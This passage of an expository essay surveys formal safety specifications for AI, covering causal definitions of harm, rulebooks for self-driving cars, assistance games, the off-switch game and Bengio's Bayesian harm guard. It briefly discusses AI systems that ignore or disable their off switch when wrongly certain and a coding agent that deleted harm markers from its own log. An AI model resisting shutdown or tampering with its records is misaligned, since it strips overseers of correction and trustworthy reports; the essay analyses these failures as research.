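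At level 4 the formula is exact, but one of its terms is a neural network that recognises pain. The network classifies every borderline case, though no person chose those classifications and nobody can read the rule behind them. Levels 5 and 6 both aim at wider coverage and differ mainly in who writes the specification. Bostrom's direct specification would need level 7 for a superintelligence that acts everywhere, but a system with a limited job does not need it.

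### A limit instead of a price

Much work on AI safety describes good behaviour with a reward function, and the AI tries to maximise its total reward. Suppose the hospital gives its robot 10 points for a delivery through the busy corridor and 9 for a delivery by the slower detour, and subtracts 100 for hitting someone. With the collision risks calculated earlier, the expected reward is about 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 9.5 points for the corridor and 9 − 0.0015 × 100 = 8.85 for the detour, so the robot takes the corridor.

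A penalty of 1,000 points reverses the choice, because the corridor then scores 5 points and the detour 7.5. If the package is more urgent and earns an extra 5 points for arriving early, the corridor scores higher again. Under the reward function, a valuable enough delivery can outweigh the risk of a collision. The hospital's 0.2 per cent limit rules out the corridor however valuable the delivery is.

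A bounded reward function can still serve as a safety specification, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that specifications can also express requirements that reward functions usually can't. One kind is a hyperproperty, which compares several possible runs of a system. For example, the hospital may want to keep visitors from learning a patient's diagnosis by watching the robot. The specification would require two runs that differ only in the diagnosis to look the same from the corridor. Another kind is a counterfactual requirement, which concerns what would have happened if the AI had acted differently. Most definitions of harm are counterfactual.

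### A definition of harm

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. In both cases, the developer also has to define harm.

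*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) is the most developed proposal that Dalrymple and colleagues draw on. (Joseph Halpern also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper.) The proposal starts from a causal model, a list of variables with an equation for each one that shows how its value depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

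They add two things to the model. One is a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, usually according to the preferences of the person affected. The other is a default utility d, the level against which to judge what happened. An action x that led to outcome o harms the person if:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default;
- H2: for some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

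The harm is strict if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened after x′.

H2 depends on what "caused" means. Under the usual "but-for" test, x caused o if o would not have happened without x. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's more permissive test, which allows one to hold some other variables at their actual values while changing x.

Suppose a man dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Almost everyone would say that the heart attack harmed him. His heart stops (S) if he has the heart attack. The cannonball kills him (K) if it hits him while his heart is still beating. He dies (D) if either S or K is true.

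| | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without the heart attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the heart attack, holding K at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The but-for test fails, because he dies in the second row too. Halpern's test allows the third row, in which he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, H1 also holds and the heart attack harmed him.

Machines could face similar cases. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. By the but-for test, the drone did not cause the deaths. An appendix to the guaranteed safe AI paper gives a simplified version of the definition that uses only the but-for test. A specification that copied it would permit an AI to do any damage that something else was about to do anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that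 the full definition of causation is more complicated and offer their version as a starting point.

### A case where the definition gives two answers

In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and will hit it in eight seconds. The standard handover gives a driver ten seconds to take control, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob. He is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision with the other car. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

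In the manufacturer's model, the car can either steer into the fence or do nothing. If we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, and it harmed him if the default is being unhurt. The harm was not strict, because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash. This supports the manufacturer's claim that the choice was justified.

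Bob's model has a third option, alerting him. He says he would then have swerved around the stationary car and returned to his lane. If he is right, the fence left him worse off than an alert would have, so it strictly harmed him.

The definition shows what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, namely whether alerting him was an option and what he would have done. It doesn't settle the dispute, and its designers say it isn't meant to. A court could investigate both questions after the crash, but an engineer writing a specification has to answer them beforehand.

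### What the author still has to choose

The author of the specification decides which actions and outcomes the model contains. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the model contains only drowning and rescue, the rescuer did no harm. If it also contains a rescue without a broken arm, whether the rescuer harmed her depends on the default.

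Whoever writes the specification also chooses the default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States the waiter can expect a tip, so the default includes it and the customer harms him. In much of Europe the default does not include a tip, even though the causal structure and the utilities can be the same. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default and consider this flexibility an advantage of their definition of harm.

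For a capable AI, whether an action counts as harm depends mostly on the default, because such an AI nearly always has some action that would have made a given person better off, which makes H2 easy to satisfy. Suppose the drone could also have warned the refugees in time. If the default is being alive, bombing them is harm, but so is staying silent, since a warning would have saved them. If the default is being dead, because they were facing death anyway, neither is harm. As long as the model records only whether the refugees live or die, no choice of default makes the bombing harm and the silence acceptable. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had that distinction built in, because it had no duty to prevent harm. Here the author would have to add it, for example by giving the two kinds of death different utilities.

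*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility, which makes it easier to say that a machine that does nothing harms nobody. Beckers and colleagues object that, on this account, a doctor who follows the guidelines does no harm even if the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, because following the guidelines is the obvious default.

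A limit on harm also requires a way to add harm up. One certain injury and a thousand separate risks of 0.1 per cent both amount to one expected injury. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues discuss a proposal by Heidari and others to apply a weighting function w to each probability before adding, which makes the total for n people w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ). If w(p) = p², the certain injury counts as 1 and the thousand risks together as 0.001. A function that gives extra weight to small probabilities would make the thousand risks count for more. Whoever writes the specification has to choose w as well as the limit.

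Comparisons of harm can even run in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments where B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and yet C is more harmful than A. A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Three equally large groups of patients would do best, second best and worst on these treatments:

| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
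|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | A | C | B |

If the harm of one treatment compared with another is the share of patients who would have done better on the other, treatments can be ranked in a circle. For example, two thirds of patients might do better on B than on A, two thirds on C than on B, and two thirds on A than on C. A is then more harmful than B, B more harmful than C, and C more harmful than A. Sawant and Stensrud would avoid the circle by ranking treatments by expected utility. Measuring every treatment against one fixed default also avoids it, because each treatment then has a single score. The problem is less serious for a gatekeeper, which doesn't have to rank plans.

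### Rules in order of priority

Many engineers specify something narrower than a general definition of harm. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they applied to self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Dalrymple and colleagues use it as the specification in their example of a self-driving car.

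In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. The score for a 45 km/h speed limit might be the time a car spends above it. The score for a rule against hurting people might be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision at least slows down. These scores are exact and easy to calculate, but narrow. For example, the second rule would barely count poisoning someone with exhaust fumes as a violation, because that transfers almost no kinetic energy.

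The rulebook also ranks some rules above others. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less. Suppose there is an obstacle in the car's lane and no time to stop. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions that are the car's fault, to avoid other collisions, and to avoid crossing the double line.

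| What the car does | Collision at fault | Other collision | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses into an empty lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stays in its lane and hits the obstacle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crosses the line and hits an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The car crosses the line if the other lane is empty, but stays in its lane and hits the obstacle if another car is coming. This addresses one of Muehlhauser and Helm's objections, that rules can conflict, because there is always a least bad option even when every option breaks a rule.

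Under this ranking, however, the car would accept a severe crash in its own lane to avoid a slight scrape that would be its fault. The specification's author can instead give both collision rules the same rank and combine their scores in a weighted sum, but then has to choose the weights. Censi and colleagues think that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities.

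They also allow a rulebook to leave some priorities open. Developers can later add priorities, or add a new rule at the bottom, such as a minor one they forgot, without reversing any preference the rulebook already expresses. A forgotten rule about something serious has to go higher up, where it can reverse those preferences, so adding it may force people to check the whole rulebook again.

### Specifying the whole car, the hardware or the boundary

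Nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues that engineers often don't need one. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe his approach, engineers specify safety for the whole system, even when they can't define correctness for a single component. For example, the specification might require a car to keep a minimum distance from every solid object. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist can still meet this specification if it keeps that distance from the person.

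This removes a vague word from the specification, but the verifier still needs information about how often the camera misses an object, which has to come from the world model.

Tegmark and Omohundro start from hardware because attackers have broken into systems with formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the machines that ran it. In their proposal, sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs based on physics, including a proof that the device will reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into "provably compliant systems", and the proof for each system would rely on the proofs for its parts.

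Most of the properties they suggest are narrow. A computer should be impossible to log in to without the right credentials. An AI chip should work only in a certain place or until a certain date, or should stop when it receives a signal. A device should erase its secret keys if someone opens it. (They also propose a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which depends much more on biology.) The terms in these specifications, such as a location, a date or a key, have few borderline cases. The properties also do not depend on what the AI computes. A chip that works only inside one building may still run a harmful program there, so they limit who can use an AI, and where, more than they limit what it does.

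Andrew Critch and Dalrymple have explored the more ambitious idea of protecting boundaries instead of encoding values. A living thing has a boundary, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, through which most of the influence between its inside and outside passes. A specification could forbid an AI from acting on the inside of a person except through channels the person controls. It would not have to define what makes a life go well, because people could decide that for themselves inside their boundaries. It would also rule out Danaher's coma and Muehlhauser and Helm's rewired brains without needing a separate rule for each.

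The proposal is attractive because boundaries, unlike happiness, are physical and might be measurable. But ordinary life involves crossing them often. A surgeon cuts through skin with the patient's consent, while a virus crosses without it, so the specification needs a definition of consent. Speech enters normally, through the ears, but can still deceive or manipulate. Someone also has to decide whether a person's boundary includes their home, savings or reputation. Answering these questions is easier than listing everything people value, but they raise several of Bostrom's questions about the First Law again.

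### Specifications that AI systems draft

Comprehensive specifications would take people a very long time to write, which is one reason for level 5, where AI systems write the parts and people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help in other ways, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software, where researchers can compare a specification with known right and wrong results.

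Even a short request can be ambiguous. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want to drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model can write an exact specification of either, but only the user can say which one is right.

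Lahiri proposes two tests for specifications that need only some examples of correct input and output. A specification is sound if it accepts all the correct examples, and complete if it rejects them once their outputs are altered. He describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result occur in both lists and that nothing occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. The experts missed this mistake, which is the same as the one in the one-clause specification of sorting, but an automatic test for completeness found it.

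People do better when they judge examples instead of formulas. In a study that Lahiri reports, a system called TiCoder found inputs on which several candidate programs disagreed and asked developers which outputs they wanted. The 15 developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent without the system. The study was small and the tasks were short, but auditors could check a draft safety specification the same way, by looking at concrete accidents it permits and saying whether they are acceptable.

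Two studies from 2026 tested more recent models. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 164 short problems, each with a description and a correct program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote a specification that passed all the tests for 28 per cent of the problems. This figure probably understates its ability, because an AI had to prove that each specification accepted the correct examples, and it managed this for only 30 per cent of the specifications written by human experts. Many other drafts failed because they were not valid code in the formal language. Every specification that passed the tests with correct examples also passed those with wrong ones, so Yang and colleagues found little sign that the models had misunderstood what the programs were for.

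The results are worse when the program is wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a problem statement and a program, without saying whether the program was correct. They had switched off the models' extended reasoning. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification. For each model, the researchers' automatic check classed the specification as faithful for about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. The check was probably too strict with GPT-5.5. It could not classify 42 per cent of that model's valid specifications, and in a sample of 50 it rated 7 as correct, while human reviewers rated 15 as correct.

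The more dangerous mistake is a specification that lets a faulty program pass.

| Model | Correct programs that passed, out of 500 | Faulty programs that passed, out of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 |

About one in five of the programs that passed GPT-5.5's specifications were faulty, as were more than half of those that passed GPT-5.4-mini's. These shares would be lower in a more typical collection, because this set contained nearly twice as many faulty programs as correct ones. In most of these cases, including 27 of GPT-5.5's 33, the model had read the faulty code and written a specification describing what the code did instead of what the problem required.

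For guaranteed safe AI, this suggests that people should settle the specification before the drafting AI sees the plan that the verifier will check, though that may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues made the models reason about the requirement before showing them the code, the success rate on faulty programs hardly changed, at 25.1 per cent compared with 25.0. Several rounds of correction raised it to 29.5 per cent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with correction.

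*Spec-Harness* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a program's behaviour a specification captures, even if verification fails. Better measures should help, though all these studies rely on problems with known answers. Researchers can test a specification of sorting against thousands of sorted lists, but testing a specification of harm would first require people to agree on thousands of cases, including some like Bob's.

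### What is left of vagueness

The second weakness Bostrom identified in explicit rules was that their wording is vague. Formal specifications have largely solved this problem for narrow properties. A limit on collisions, a date on which a chip stops working and a minimum distance from solid objects all have definite meanings, although someone still has to connect the symbols to the world through sensors and a world model.

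Specification writers can often avoid borderline cases by forbidding more than they need to. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications conservative, because satisfying them is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a cleaning robot must never touch anyone, its specification needs no definition of harm by contact, and Bostrom's question about the sadist doesn't arise. But the robot also cannot help a person who has fallen. A surgical robot cannot work under such a rule, so specification writers have to say which cuts are harmful.

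Whoever writes a formal specification of a broad concept like harm must decide what the concept covers. The definition by Beckers and colleagues determines whether harm occurred in every case its model covers, once someone has chosen the options, utilities and default. This improves on the word "harm" because people can see, dispute and change those choices. But choosing a default for every kind of situation requires much of the moral judgement that Bostrom thought people would be unable to write down.

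But precision also removes the judge's common sense, which Bostrom valued in law, because a formula settles hard cases in advance, including those its author never thought of. An author who had not imagined the drone could copy the simplified definition of harm in good faith, and the verifier would then approve the bombing.

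## Specifications that are learned or left uncertain

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both helped write the guaranteed safe AI paper, have each proposed a way to avoid settling every hard case in advance. Russell wants a machine that starts out uncertain of its goal and learns it from people. Bengio wants one that weighs many theories about the world, including what counts as harm, and blocks an action if harm is too likely under plausible theories.

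### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gave Russell's idea a mathematical form. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that the person pursues it well. A robot that simply adopted this reward function would have the wrong goal. For example, after watching someone get coffee every morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

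In their game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, the robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward. The game consists of:

- a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aᴴ, the robot's action aᴿ and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants;
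- a prior, which is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight.

Only the human knows θ. Both players know everything else, and both receive the reward R. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although nobody programmed teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Their example is about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples:

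| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

She gives up 0.02 by making one of each, but gains 4.1 because the robot guesses better. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

This example proves the paper's theorem that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the present state and the robot's current belief about θ, which makes such games much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. These results apply to a real household only as far as the game describes it. Russell calls the aim "provably beneficial" AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could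 check this property within an assistance game.

### When asking is better than acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used the same approach to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

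Suppose a robot could clear out a hospital storeroom. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that this is worth 10 to the staff, and a 20 per cent chance that it would throw away something they need, which would be worth −20. (These figures are invented.)

| The robot's choice | Expected value to the staff |
|---|---|
| Clear the room at once | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask, and let the staff decide | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

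Asking is better because the staff know what they need and will stop the robot only when clearing the room would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, asking is never worse than the other two choices. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that was certain the action was worth 4 would gain nothing by asking.

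The result changes if people make mistakes. If the staff give the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so asking is better only if e is below one third. If the robot is 98 per cent sure that clearing the room is good, asking is better only if e is below about 4 per cent. If the robot is completely sure, any chance of a mistaken refusal is a reason to ignore the staff. Ignoring people is sometimes right. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain also has a reason to ignore people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, only an uncertain robot leaves its off switch working.

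Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

Within these limits, the assistance game improves on the Gödel machine, which had a reason to protect its first utility function. An assistance robot instead treats being switched off as evidence that its estimate was wrong. As long as the robot remains uncertain about the right things, this addresses the fourth of Bostrom's weaknesses, the need to get the rules right on the first attempt.

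### Whether behaviour reveals preferences

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that most kinds of data cannot uniquely identify a reward function, even in unlimited quantities. If the woman in the office example always made whatever she valued most at that moment, her choice to make two staples would be consistent with every θ below 0.5, and watching her make a thousand more staples would not narrow the range.

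The problem is worse if people may be irrational, because an observer then has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Someone who makes staples may like staples, or may like paperclips and choose badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that preferring simple explanations does not solve this. "She picks what she likes best" is hardly simpler than "she picks what she likes least", and the two predict the same behaviour when paired with opposite preferences.

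A robot therefore needs an assumption about how people act on their preferences, and the results can depend heavily on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task by varying how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it assumed perfect behaviour, too many different preferences predicted the same path for the robot to tell them apart.

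A wrong assumption can also produce false certainty. Suppose the woman in the office is teaching, but the robot assumes she is only maximising the value of her own two items. Her θ is 0.49, so she makes one of each. Under the robot's assumption, she would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot becomes certain of that wrong value. The mistake is harmless here because 50 of each is still best for her. In the storeroom, the same kind of mistake would remove the robot's reason to ask.

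One reply is that people in an assistance game can teach the robot, so their behaviour can be more informative than that of someone who ignores it. In the navigation task, a normal expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, while a teacher visited both valuable areas. The robot learned more from the teacher. The off-switch result also suggests that the robot does not need to identify θ exactly, because it can ask when the remaining uncertainty affects its choice. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so these difficulties are not unique to their approach.

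The first two replies are good, but both rely on the robot's model of the human. Human and robot have to understand the teaching in the same way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The third reply is fair as a comparison between approaches, but it does not strengthen a guarantee when the model of the human is wrong.

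The number of possible reward parameters is becoming less of an obstacle. Earlier experiments used about ten or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a different problem, in which a robot serves several humans with different preferences, and each may gain by misleading it about what they want. In the paper's version, people reveal their preferences through choices that affect their own rewards. Misleading the robot therefore means giving up some reward, which reduces the temptation but doesn't always remove it.

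Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build a machine that provably arrives at the right purpose, instead of giving it a fixed one. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to indirect normativity than to direct specification, since people write a procedure for finding the goal. But they also specify which goals the procedure can find, so the first weakness, incomplete coverage, now applies to the list of possible preferences instead of the list of rules. In the office example, θ describes only the relative value of paperclips and staples. If the woman minds the noise of the machinery, no demonstration can teach the robot this, because no value of θ represents it.

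### Bengio's cautious committee

Bengio's proposal estimates the danger of what another system is about to do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain it with a committee of wise people. Each member has a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. The member with the correct theory may be outvoted on whether an action is dangerous, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability of harm cannot exceed it.

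Real theories do not fit the data equally well, so the guard calculates how plausible each one is. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a theory is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The guard ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory on its list if the theory's posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The harm bound then says that if

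α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) for any theory τ on the list.

The proof uses the fact that the true theory produced the data, so its posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never drops below δ times the theory's prior. In that case it always exceeds α, so the true theory stays on the list, and the largest estimate on the list is at least as large as the true theory's.

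Suppose a robot asks to cross a ward where patients have weak immune systems, and "harm" means that it causes an infection. The guard has four theories, each with a prior of 0.25. (The figures are again invented.)

| Theory | Posterior after the data | Chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.08 | 5% |
| D | 0.02 | 90% |

The hospital blocks anything with more than a 3 per cent chance of infection. Averaging over the theories gives 2.3 per cent, so a guard that used the average would let the robot through. The cautious guard's decision depends on α:

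| α | Theories on the list | Bound on the chance of infection | Probability that the bound holds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.2% | at least about 60% | allow |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | 5% | at least about 80% | block |
| 0.01 | A, B, C, D | 90% | at least about 96% | block |

A stronger guarantee therefore requires the guard to account for less plausible theories. With a million equally likely theories instead of four, a 95 per cent guarantee would need an α below 0.00000005, and the list could then include some very far-fetched theories.

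The bound assumes that the true theory is one of those under consideration and has a prior above zero. It also assumes that the set of theories is countable, that the guard can calculate the posteriors, and that each theory gives a probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent observations, but it holds only after some unknown number of them. An AI's actions also affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent.

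They tested the guards on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. The agent earned rewards by pulling arms, but the machine exploded if a single reward was too high, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. With a low α, the guard rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also lost most of the rewards. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. The risk threshold was also hard to choose. Even a guard that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10 per cent risk at each step, since 25 such steps give about a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion.

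### Where "harm" comes from

Bengio and colleagues write that developers do not have to write down a safety constraint and only need to build a process that produces data about harm. They also assume that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the posterior covers the different ways to interpret the words. This keeps the guard from committing to one wrong reading, but it doesn't determine which reading is right. In Bostrom's sadist example, if the guard gives a 10 per cent probability to the reading on which stopping the sadist counts as harm, and its threshold is 3 per cent, it will not let a robot protect his victim, because vague wording, the second weakness, has made it more cautious.

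Data about harm can also fit more than one theory. Under one theory, H = 1 when harm occurs, and under another, H = 1 when the system records harm. Both predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no amount of evidence can separate them. The coding agent that deleted the markers in its own log was exploiting this kind of gap between harm and its record. The cautious guard offers partial protection. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list, and if tampering with the records counts as harm under the first, the guard can block the first attempt. If the recording fails anyway, the new data will favour the wrong theory.

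### Scientist AI

The guard must also be trustworthy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals in the world. People could use it for research, or to estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause various harms and block the action if the risk exceeds their tolerance. The paper's view of written rules is close to Bostrom's. It says that formally stating the difference between right and wrong without listing every case seems impossible, and compares the task to writing laws without loopholes.

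*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes how to train such a system. The training data would present most text as a claim someone made, and the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true. It should then learn to explain what people write instead of imitating them, including when they write about their goals. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers. In use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted odds of harm are too much higher with the answer than with no answer.

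Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would leave too high a risk of harm even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a seriously harmful plan would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because training never rewards such plans. The second argument is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C.

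The result covers hidden aims but not honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures harm by the ideal posterior, so dangers that the data do not reveal do not count. Bengio and colleagues state what converting text into claims must achieve, but have no finished algorithm for it. They also say that the system is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. It is much better at estimating whether a patient will die than whether an outcome is morally wrong, so people still need to express "harm" largely in factual terms.

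### What people still write

| Part | Assistance game | Bayesian guard |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilities | The family of reward functions | The set of theories |
| Starting beliefs | The prior over θ | The prior over theories |
| Link to evidence | A model of how people act on their preferences | The process that produces data about harm |
| Standard | Maximise the human's reward | Keep the probability of H below a threshold |
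| Level of caution | Follows from the robot's uncertainty | The threshold and α |

Russell's proposal directly specifies the game in which the robot learns the goal, but not the goal itself. Bengio's guard descends more directly from explicit rules. A rule such as "The probability of H must not exceed 3 per cent" has the same form as the hospital robot's limit on collisions, except that the guard learns part of the meaning of H and most of the model that predicts it.

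The two proposals also differ in how easily people can correct what they wrote. A hospital can lower the guard's threshold or add infections to H without the consent of the AI that the guard restrains. The assistance robot's choices, however, depend partly on its prior. If that prior gives no probability to what people actually want, the robot may become certain of something else and then have no reason to let anyone correct it.

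## World models and whether they remove vagueness and surprise

A hospital that governed its delivery robot by listing situations would need separate rules for wet floors, beds left in the corridor and visitors who stop to look at their phones, and it would still miss some situations. It could instead set a limit of 0.2 per cent on the chance of hitting someone, without listing any situations. If the world model includes how the wheels grip and how people move, the verifier can calculate whether a trip over a wet floor stays within the limit, even if whoever wrote the specification never thought about wet floors.

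World models are the main reason to expect formal specifications to escape the first of Bostrom's weaknesses, incomplete coverage. The person writing the specification states what must not happen, and the world model supplies the ways it could happen. Weld and Etzioni's softbot had a small version of this, since its rule about backups covered files nobody had named, but its planner used only the effects someone had written down for each action.

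### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models, like specifications, by how much safety each would give if it worked.

- Level 0 is no model. Assumptions about the world are hidden in the AI's training data, for example that other days in the hospital will resemble the recorded ones.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator that predicts what happens next but that nobody can read.
- Level 2 is a machine-learned system that generates causal models with probabilities. People can test it by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already proposed.
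- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4 uses models that someone has proved to be "sound abstractions" of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5 again has no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

A rule that the robot's software never commands a speed above a certain limit could reach level 5 because it concerns only the software's output, but a rule about collisions could not, because in some possible worlds people throw themselves at robots.

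One system can combine several levels, with stronger models of its sensors than of the people around it. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, whose surroundings they know or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models of human users, economies and ecosystems can be accurate enough, so machines would have to learn or write those models.

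A higher level of world model does not make the specification's words any less vague. To prove that a model containing people is a sound abstraction of physics, someone has to define which arrangements of matter count as a person. A level 1 simulator may represent people internally, but nobody can identify where. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a coarser model can make a specification easier to express but predicts less accurately.

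### Simple models that allow too much

An abstraction replaces a detailed system with a simpler model that has fewer states. It is sound if every change of state in the real system has a matching change in the model. Anything impossible in the model is then impossible in the real system, but the model may also allow things the real system cannot do.

Imagine that the robot moves at most one metre per step and stands still whenever someone is within two metres. People also move at most one metre per step. The model needs only three states:

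| State | Distance to the nearest person | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | more than 2 metres | clear, close |
| Close | 2 metres or less, without contact | clear, close, touching |
| Touching | none | any |

In the "clear" state, the gap can shrink by at most two metres in one step, so it cannot close completely. In the "close" state, the robot stands still, but a person can walk into it. The verifier can therefore prove that the robot never runs into anyone while it is moving. The three states represent infinitely many arrangements of people, so the proof covers cases nobody listed, such as a visitor with a phone, a patient on crutches or a doctor walking backwards.

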